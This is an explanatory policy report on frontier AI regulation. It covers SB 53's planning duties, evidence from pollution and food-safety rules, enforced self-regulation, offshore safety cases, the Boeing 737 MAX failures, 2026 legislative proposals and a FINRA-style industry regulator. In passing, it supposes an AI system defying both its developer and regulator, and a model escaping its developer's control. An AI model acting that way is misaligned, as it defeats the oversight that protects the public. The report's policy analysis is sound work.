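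In practice, this means a cycle that managers call "plan-do-check-act". A company documents what its system is for and how it could fail, puts procedures in place, checks whether they work, corrects them and starts again. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona one night in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

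They leave lawmakers with three questions:

- **When should the law require a leash?** If the law would regulate a person doing the same task, it should presumably regulate an AI system that does it. Otherwise, lawmakers should ask what is the worst that could happen. A bad film recommendation might cost a streaming service some customers, so it hardly justifies a planning duty.
- **What should the law require?** The duties should become stricter as the potential harm grows, or if a system has caused trouble before. They could include more frequent monitoring, publication of test results and even government approval of the plan.
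- **Who oversees the system?** The company's managers and engineers oversee the AI, and the regulator oversees the company. Coglianese and Crum think that some form of auditing is necessary, because companies may otherwise only go through the motions.

By this standard SB 53 is a fairly loose leash. It applies to the right companies, but it provides for neither inspections nor audits.

The argument about variety is also stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety laws. Coglianese and Crum have to cover cars, social media and hiring software, while SB 53 deals with only a few catastrophic risks. A legislature could write specific rules for some of those risks without predicting every use of AI. Coglianese and Crum accept that targeted rules can be combined with a planning duty. For example, the law could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm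 themselves.

### Whether planning laws reduce harm

The best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to prevent pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare factories in these states with factories elsewhere. Factories that had to plan were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, and they cut their toxic releases by more. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report of the research project behind the study, puts the difference at 30 percent.

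This is an impressive result for laws that set no limit on pollution. The Massachusetts law did not require factories to carry out their plans, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 percent of facilities there reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Planning seems to have helped them find changes that were worth making anyway. If that explains the result, the benefit should shrink as factories run out of cheap improvements.

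The pollution figures may also overstate the decline, because a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. It can drop below the threshold, stop reporting and continue to pollute. Stavins and Miller found that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. This makes the size of the benefit from planning less certain, but not necessarily 40 percent smaller, because factories in other states faced similar thresholds.

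The evidence on food is also encouraging. In *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended HACCP to fruit juice. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. It uses data from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period.

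However, the juice rule set a performance standard as well as requiring processors to plan. Just Food reported that they had to reduce the most resistant germs 100,000-fold. The total therefore doesn't show how many illnesses were prevented by the planning and how many by the standard.

A plan also achieves little if the firm has no step at which it can remove the hazard. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which is critical of HACCP, gives the example of raw oysters. Sellers had no way to remove the contamination, and illnesses from oysters had almost doubled by 2011 despite the rule. A developer that publishes its model's weights has a similar problem, because it can no longer monitor how people use the model or cut off those who misuse it.

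Many food companies planned badly, at least at first. Coglianese and Lazer report that most fish processors still had inadequate plans three years after the FDA's rule took effect. The US Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat, reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, mostly because they had not fully analysed their hazards. Even so, salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

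Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found a different weakness in the mining industry, where companies with good corporate safety systems still had failures at individual mines. Developers have fewer sites, but there could be a similar gap between the framework some staff write and the practice of the teams that train and use the models, which a regulator would miss if it read only the framework.

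### One risk under SB 53

Suppose a developer is training a model that may be able to break into computer networks. The developer first has to decide which attacks to plan for. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directs the model, the attack may fall outside the definition, so the developer could leave this more familiar danger out of its framework. The table uses the example of an attack without meaningful human oversight, which the law does cover.

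| Step | What SB 53 requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the danger | Cover attacks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage | Which targets and methods to consider |
| Set a threshold | Explain how it sets thresholds | How capable is too capable |
| Test the model | Explain how it tests | The tasks, the tools and the number of attempts |
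| Add safeguards | Describe them and review them before release | How much risk may remain |
| Involve outsiders | Describe how it uses them | How much they do and what they see |
| Use the model internally | Send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments | Which systems the model can reach |
| Release the model | Publish a summary of the assessments and results | Whether the model is safe enough |
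| Monitor the model | Report critical safety incidents | How hard to look for misuse |
| Revise the framework | Review it every year and publish material changes | Whether to tighten or loosen the threshold |

These decisions can determine the outcome. Imagine that the model takes over a simulated company network in 30 percent of attempts. If the developer's threshold is success in more than half of attempts, the model is safely below it. But if the threshold is at least one success in ten attempts, the chance that the model crosses it is

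1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

assuming that each attempt is independent. The second threshold is closer to the real danger, since an attacker can usually try more than once. But a developer could publish either threshold, follow it honestly and comply with SB 53.

One defense of leaving so much open is that lawmakers don't yet know the right threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies without locking in bad ones. Stavins and Miller also suggest using planning duties when a stricter standard would be expensive and its benefits uncertain, because regulators can get some improvement while they learn more. This is a reasonable first step, but California will learn much less if developers run weak tests.

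### Planning well for the wrong goal

A developer could follow the whole cycle carefully and still aim to avoid lawsuits or protect a release date rather than protect the public. Coglianese and Lazer's model shows when this matters. In it, a firm decides whether to study its risks and whether to act on what it finds. What the law has to require depends on which of these the firm would do for its own benefit.

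| Does studying the risk pay? | Does acting on the findings pay? | What the law has to require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary programmes to cut waste |
| No | Yes | A plan | The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Action, and enough openness to see what the firm found | A firm that looks for savings and finds only expensive ways to cut pollution |
| No | No | Both a plan and action | Food safety |

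Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. The most expensive AI safeguards, such as withholding a finished model, also fall under it. SB 53 requires firms to make a plan and act on it, but a firm that is forced to act on what it finds is less willing to look for problems.

In their example, a firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to it. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not do it. Under SB 53, a large developer cannot skip such studies altogether, but it can avoid the test most likely to trigger an expensive safeguard.

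Coglianese and Crum distinguish three ways in which an AI system's goals can go wrong. The company may have bad goals that the system serves, the company may share the regulator's goals but train the system badly, or the system may defy both the company and the regulator. A duty to plan for risks is most useful in the second case, where the company wants to find its mistakes. It may help in the third case if the company tests for defiance. It does little in the first case unless someone outside the company can challenge the plan.

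The objection is therefore right about planning duties that nobody enforces. Food regulators partly addressed the problem by adding minimum standards, such as those for germs in juice and salmonella in meat. A frontier AI law could likewise specify tests that every developer must run and results that must delay a release. But lawmakers turned to planning duties partly because good measures of AI risk are scarce, so minimum standards could cover only some of the danger.

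### What the regulator needs

According to Coglianese and Lazer, when firms gain little from acting on their findings, the regulator needs to see the data behind a firm's plan, employ people who can judge whether the plan fits the data, and check that the firm follows the plan. Penalties for false records and protection for whistleblowers help the regulator trust the data.

Having inspectors on site isn't enough. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials at the department's two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. The FDA visited fish processors once a year, and during about half of these visits the production line the inspector had come to see wasn't running.

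Coglianese defends meta-regulation, citing evidence that it can work, but he calls one case in which regulators were passive and weak "regulatory abdication." SB 53 could end up the same way if California only collects documents.

A frontier AI regulator would oversee so few companies that a small team of experts could read every framework closely and question the people who wrote it. Coglianese and Lazer recommend involving the regulator early when a good plan is hard to define in advance, firms have reasons to hide what they know, and there are few enough firms to make early involvement practical. Canada, for example, approves fish processors' plans before they take effect. All three conditions hold for frontier AI, so Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning supports more government involvement than SB 53 provides.

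## Government approval of rules that developers write

Canadian officials approve fish processors' plans before the plans take effect, and a government could do the same with a frontier developer's safety framework. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) sets out how such a system might operate, though he called the idea "impractical". He drew on a research programme that had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies.

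### How the model works

1. The government orders each company to write a set of rules that fits its own circumstances.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first, and the agency can't approve anything below the minimum standards that the legislature has set.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group, which does most of the inspecting.
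4. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
5. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, partly by looking at how many offenders the company has disciplined.
6. Breaking an approved rule is a legal offence.

California's SB 53 requires neither government approval of developers' rules nor a director's report. If a regulator had approved Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy under enforced self-regulation, Anthropic would have needed the regulator's consent to drop its promise to pause.

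Braithwaite wanted companies to have their own inspectors because they see more than government inspectors do. At one Australian drug factory, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A company's inspectors can also test staff covertly. One manager slipped under-strength samples into a laboratory's work to see whether staff would report the result or assume a mistake and write down 100 percent. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do that. An AI developer's safety staff could similarly weaken a safeguard in secret to see whether the evaluation team noticed.

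A company that can find its own problems may not want to fix them. Braithwaite thought managers would usually ignore internal advice that cost more than it saved, so his proposal required the compliance director to report them to the government when they did. Suppose an AI company's safety team concludes that a model needs an extra safeguard and the chief executive releases it without one. Braithwaite's proposal would require the head of the team to report the decision, whereas SB 53 protects an employee who chooses to tell the state.

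### Braithwaite's case for and against

Braithwaite also claimed the usual advantages of letting firms write rules: a better fit, faster changes and lower costs for the taxpayer. He argued that the rules would cover more of what a company does, and that companies could try new kinds of safeguard. Managers would feel more committed to rules they had written, and staff would have one rulebook to follow instead of two. Internal inspectors would catch and discipline more offenders, and prosecutors would win more easily against a company that had broken its own clear rule. Most managers would find it easiest to obey the compliance group.

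He also defended letting the rules differ between companies, using an argument by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A stricter standard raises the cost of compliance but not the expected penalty for a breach, so some firms stop complying. Past a certain point, tightening the standard makes the industry's overall performance worse. An agency that approves rules one company at a time can demand more of the firms that can comply cheaply. By the same argument, a state that approved demanding frameworks for frontier AI but kept SB 53's $1 million maximum fine would soon reach the point where stricter rules make overall performance worse.

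Braithwaite lists nearly as many weaknesses. Agencies would have to read a vast number of rules, and companies would face paperwork and delay. Industry might find it easier to co-opt the regulator. Companies would write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. Courts might struggle with offences that apply to a single firm, and company-written rules would carry less moral authority than statutes. In some cases government inspectors would do the job more efficiently, and no law could fully guarantee the compliance group's independence.

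Public comment adds to the delay. Braithwaite cites figures from 1973, when the American nuclear regulator took an average of six months to approve a construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing.

Because there are so few frontier developers, the amount of material officials would have to review is less of a concern than the risk that companies would co-opt them. The same few officials would negotiate with the same few companies for years.

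### The offshore safety case

British regulation of offshore oil comes close to the model. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that a government inspection in June 1988 had been too superficial to reveal obvious failings in how the operator ran the platform. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for encouraging oil production. On Cullen's recommendation, the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and introduced the safety case.

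A safety case is a document in which an operator identifies what could cause a major accident on a particular installation and shows that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Regulations from 1992 prohibited an installation from operating until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case. After that, the operator committed an offence if it broke the procedures it had described, and it needed HSE's acceptance for any material change.

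No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. This is weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were rare before 1988 too. A company can also have its safety case accepted and then maintain its equipment poorly. When HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found serious shortcomings in how some companies maintained the equipment that prevents major accidents.

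### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, shows how the internal compliance group in Braithwaite's model can fail. The FAA writes the airworthiness standards itself, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking of a design against them. These employees resemble Braithwaite's compliance group because they represent the FAA while the manufacturer pays them.

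Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transport committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond in four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found that none had reported it to the agency. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

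The FAA didn't understand MCAS, the Boeing system it was certifying. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing in 2016. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they didn't. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had a few dozen staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees did work the FAA had delegated to the company.

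### What separated the two regimes

HSE and the FAA both employed capable engineers, but HSE's specialists received a single argument about the whole installation and could then visit it. The FAA's engineers got their information about MCAS from the company in pieces, and technical skill was of little use to those who didn't know that the design had changed.

The regimes also depended on company staff to different degrees. HSE itself judged the safety case, while the FAA had delegated many judgements to company staff. When Boeing's representatives withheld information, the FAA had few other ways to get it. Braithwaite's criminal penalty for silence is aimed at this problem. Congress took a milder approach in December 2020, requiring the FAA to approve the individuals a manufacturer chooses for this work and making it illegal for their supervisors to interfere.

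Both regulators could legally refuse approval. The FAA could have withheld the 737 MAX's certificate, but the House investigation described other cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. HSE was not responsible for promoting oil production, which probably made it easier to refuse. The comparison is limited because oil platforms and airliners fail in different ways and neither country ran a controlled trial. Still, it suggests that a power to refuse is of little use if regulators are reluctant to use it or never see the evidence that would justify a refusal.

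### What approval of a safety framework would involve

Under Braithwaite's proposal, the agency approves a company's rules once rather than licensing each model. The company can then release any model that satisfies those rules. The agency therefore needs a standard for judging the rules.

Braithwaite suggests several ways for a legislature to set a standard for approving companies' rules. It could tell a mining agency to approve only rules that would halve deaths by a certain year, list criteria that every company's rules must meet, or define a level of danger that is intolerable in any circumstances. A target for halving deaths wouldn't work for catastrophic AI risk, because there is no annual death toll to halve. A list of criteria would be easier to apply. For example, an agency could reject any framework that has no conditions for halting development, or that counts a model as safe when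 it succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A test of reasonable practicability would also be possible, but AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of data on leaks that offshore operators can use to estimate the chance of a fire.

The agency would also need evidence, beyond a written description, that the framework's tests can detect the danger. Officials would have to see the results of past tests, including the ones that went badly, and run some of their own on the company's most capable model. They would then have to keep checking, as HSE's later inspections showed.

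Government review could be slow compared with how often developers revise their frameworks. Under the 1992 regulations, an operator had to submit the safety case for a new production platform at least six months before starting up. Google DeepMind published versions of its framework in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, about eight months apart. If each version had needed a six-month review, the company would have been waiting for approval about three-quarters of the time. It could still have released models under an already approved framework during a review, but that framework might not cover a model with a new kind of dangerous ability.

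A sensible law could let a developer tighten a threshold at once and tell the agency afterwards, but require permission before the developer loosens one. Some changes, such as replacing one test with another, are hard to classify as tightening or loosening, and the agency would have to decide those quickly.

Approving and enforcing the developers' frameworks requires government staff who understand frontier models and don't depend on the developers for information. Testing the models and inspecting the companies would take many more of these staff than reading the frameworks, and the government would compete for them with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

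### Three proposals from 2026

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for strengthening state law. The three proposals differ most in who decides whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

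| | ARI blueprint | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of adequacy | Federal regulator sets minimum standards | Commerce Department can't set one | State sets baseline standards |
| Evidence | Government tests models and inspects companies | Outside evaluators review companies and models | Licensed verifiers test models and send unredacted findings to the state |
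| Timing | Continuous, with tests at critical stages | Regular reviews | Throughout training, development and deployment |
| Later changes | Safety margins can't fall below those of the previous cycle | Stronger federal standards need a new Act of Congress | Companies can't go below the state baseline |
| Staffing | Government examiners, with accredited private verifiers perhaps joining later | Evaluators who certify themselves | Private verifiers whose licences the state can revoke |
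| Stopping a model | Emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Court order only | Immediate state order, which the developer can challenge in court |

ARI's blueprint is the closest to enforced self-regulation. Each developer would write its own framework, and federal examiners would check both that the developer follows the framework and that the framework meets the federal minimum. Private verifiers could help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but not whether the frameworks meet the minimum. The regulator could penalise a developer that falls short.

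The blueprint relies on continuing examination and doesn't describe a formal approval before a framework takes effect. It partly makes up for this with a rule that development or deployment should stop while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. In practice, a regulator could use that rule to refuse a weak framework.

ARI expects the government to eventually struggle with the volume of examinations rather than the expertise they require. This is probably too optimistic, since the FAA had certified aircraft for decades and still misunderstood MCAS. ARI's blueprint does propose special hiring and pay, and an oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's team for the largest banks. These measures should help if Congress funds them.

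Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would create meta-regulation with outside checks but without government approval of developers' safety plans. Developers would publish the plans and report serious incidents, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, and evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) points out that the department could never set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model.

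The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The model might cause catastrophic harm before officials had gathered enough evidence to persuade the court.

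This was a retreat from Anthropic's June proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as FAA-style testing with a government power to block or reverse deployments that fail. The draft's caution has a reasonable defence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought limiting emergency powers might make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's own models by private letter four months earlier. But that argument supports judicial review of a shutdown much better than forbidding the department to set any standards. Bullock himself considered the draft weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that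 gives the government strong rule-making powers.

California's recommendations would move away from firm-written rules. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed private bodies would turn those standards into tests. This is closer to conventional regulation with private inspectors than to enforced self-regulation, because companies would no longer write the most important rules. The shutdown requirement does resemble Braithwaite's model, since each developer would have to write its own plan for shutting down its models, outsiders would verify the plan, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

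The recommendations also address the independence problem that Boeing exposed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Whistleblower protection falls short of a compliance director's duty to report, because a whistleblower can still choose to say nothing.

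An earlier Californian proposal came closer to requiring prior approval. Under this proposed ballot initiative, which the state's fiscal adviser reviewed in January 2026, a commission would examine AI companies' protection plans and issue or revoke annual certificates (Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026)). Annual certification would give the regulator a regular chance to refuse approval, but a year is a long time between reviews if a company rewrites its framework every eight months.

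### What has happened since

Anthropic began to revise its position within days of the leak. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In a longer reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the company wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

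Dario Amodei then published a tougher outline on 30 November. It includes independent testing, a government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and that states could go beyond the federal minimum. The outline fixes several of the draft's main weaknesses, but its central check is on the models, and a government could adopt it without approving a developer's framework.

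Amodei's outline also gives some idea of how much delay a developer might accept. He suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. Even 90 days is half the time that offshore operators had to allow.

None of the three proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. California's legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on the recommendations when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In Congress, Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but the shape of federal AI policy is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues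 (2026).

Weaker proposals have fared better recently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. Its coverage ends before that summer's hacking incidents and the election that followed. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

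## An industry regulator under government supervision

Governments struggle to hire the experts they would need to approve and check each developer's rules. They could instead supervise an industry body, called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), that writes the rules and does most of the inspecting. An SRO has long overseen American stockbrokers, and in 2026 the head of Google DeepMind and several others proposed something similar for frontier AI.

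The nuclear operators' institute had no legal power to demand a member's records, and the Frontier Model Forum can't make a developer join. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) has the legal power to do both.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas explains that a brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

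FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and how firms supervise their staff, but the SEC has the final say. A major revision goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it from the business permanently. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

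The SEC also requires most of FINRA's board to come from outside the industry. It began demanding more outsiders after a 1994 scandal involving Nasdaq dealers, whom FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police. The dealers had been avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide.

### How the electricity grid differs

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) plays a similar role for the electricity grid. It was an industry association for decades before Congress gave it legal powers after a 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States. Christopher Covino, writing for the think tank CEPA, explains that NERC writes and enforces standards on dangers ranging from cyberattacks to solar storms. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and can request new ones.

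FERC has less control over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself, though it rarely does.

The difference matters because an SRO under no pressure would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stopping. Thomas would let an AI supervisor set a deadline for a new rule and take over writing it if the SRO's response fell short.

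### The proposals of 2026

Thomas first suggested a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for frontier AI in April 2026, with the Frontier Model Forum as its starting point. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea and named it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body similar to FINRA. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

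The US Treasury also had a plan for an AI industry regulator. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Their sources were anonymous, and one said that President Trump had not yet seen it.

| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Thomas's July design | Treasury plan, as reported |
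|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent majority of two or three seats | Not reported |
| Supervisor | A federal agency, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government, with no agency named | A new agency within Commerce | SEC |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with 10^26 operations, until a test of capability replaces this | Developers whose models pass benchmarks that the body sets | The same 10^26 threshold at first, which the supervisor can change | Not reported |
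| Before release | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, which later becomes compulsory | The model must pass safety tests | Some form of vetting |
| Enforcement | Annual audits, with no penalties specified | Eventually, no American release without passing | Inspections, extra tests, fines and suspension, with appeals | Not reported |

Google's proposal would change the least at first. Until the FARO had its own standards, each developer would keep writing its own framework, and an auditor would check once a year that the developer had followed it. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit, just as it can comply with California's SB 53. The developer could respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO confidentially. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described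 the audits as voluntary.

Hassabis would go further, since the body he proposes could eventually keep a model off the American market and might coordinate a slowdown. But only Thomas describes a full system of enforcement. Inspectors would examine how a developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass the tests.

The proposals also differ on who decides which companies are frontier developers. Hassabis would leave this to the standards body. Thomas would give it to the supervisor, because existing members could otherwise define the category to suit themselves.

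### Why no such regulator existed by December

Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that work on the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

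Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that SAFA would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would accredit auditors and write rules for reporting incidents, but its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. By early December, SAFA had apparently not launched.

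*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes FINRA as the model for SAFA. But SAFA would set its rules without a government agency's approval, and it couldn't force developers to join unless a statute gave it that power. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first group whose models it assessed.

The federal government has meanwhile concentrated on the White House Accord. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitments the White House announced did not include a self-regulatory organization.

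An SRO would also need a capable supervisor. Thomas would build one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department unit that tests models. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the unit, since renamed, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year. That budget would pay for about ten good AI engineers, who Thomas estimates cost about $1 million a year each.

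### The case for an SRO

The simplest argument for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is that it could pay its staff more than a government agency can. Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million a year, but a private body could pay that much from industry fees. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom, but says it has never done so, whereas it has repeatedly created SROs.

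An SRO could also change its rules quickly. If it followed FINRA's procedure, an improved test of a model's hacking ability could take effect on the day the SRO published it, and the supervisor could reverse the change later.

Developers could lend experts to the SRO to help draft its tests. Thomas also proposes that each company appoint safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could license the officers who approve a company's tests. A licence would make these officers personally accountable, and because they could take it to another employer, they might find it easier to refuse to approve a weak test.

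Supporters also expect rivals to want each other inspected. Any given rule burdens some developers more than others, so Thomas argues that at least one will always benefit from enforcing it. This is plausible when a rule mainly affects one company, since a developer that had fallen behind would welcome the leader's model failing a test. It is less convincing when a rule costs every member money, as a longer testing period would. The Nasdaq dealers, for example, were rivals but all benefited from wide margins.

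Compulsory membership would hold Anthropic's American competitors to the same rules, which would at least address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Foreign developers would be harder to regulate. Thomas proposes barring American cloud companies from offering foreign models that haven't met the SRO's rules, but he concedes that a determined user could still get them.

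### How the SEC took over

Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) may lose their advantages as the government takes more control. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Congress had given the exchanges broad authority to regulate themselves in 1934, and later extended this approach to brokers who traded outside them.

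Self-regulation did not meet the securities market's needs, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve the rules of self-regulatory organizations (SROs), review their disciplinary decisions and write its own requirements. An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that a powerful AI regulator would likewise come under growing government control. An SRO loses the speed that justified it as its supervisor has to approve more of its work.

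This history only partly weakens the case for an AI SRO. The Cato essay accepts that some of the takeover was justified, and FINRA still does much of the daily work, which the industry pays for. Thomas reports that the SEC has compared SROs with other designs and consistently preferred them, although the SEC was partly judging its own system. Still, an AI supervisor would probably intervene sooner than the SEC did, because it couldn't spend forty years learning from failures that might be catastrophic. Earlier intervention would probably make an AI SRO slower than its supporters claim.

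### Limits on private power

The American Constitution may require the government to supervise an industry regulator closely from the start. Congress generally can't give a private body coercive power and leave it unsupervised. Courts have let private bodies help regulate as long as public officials keep the ultimate authority.

FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through an expedited process. A federal appeals court concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The Cato essay notes that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a more recent private regulator, has faced similar objections.

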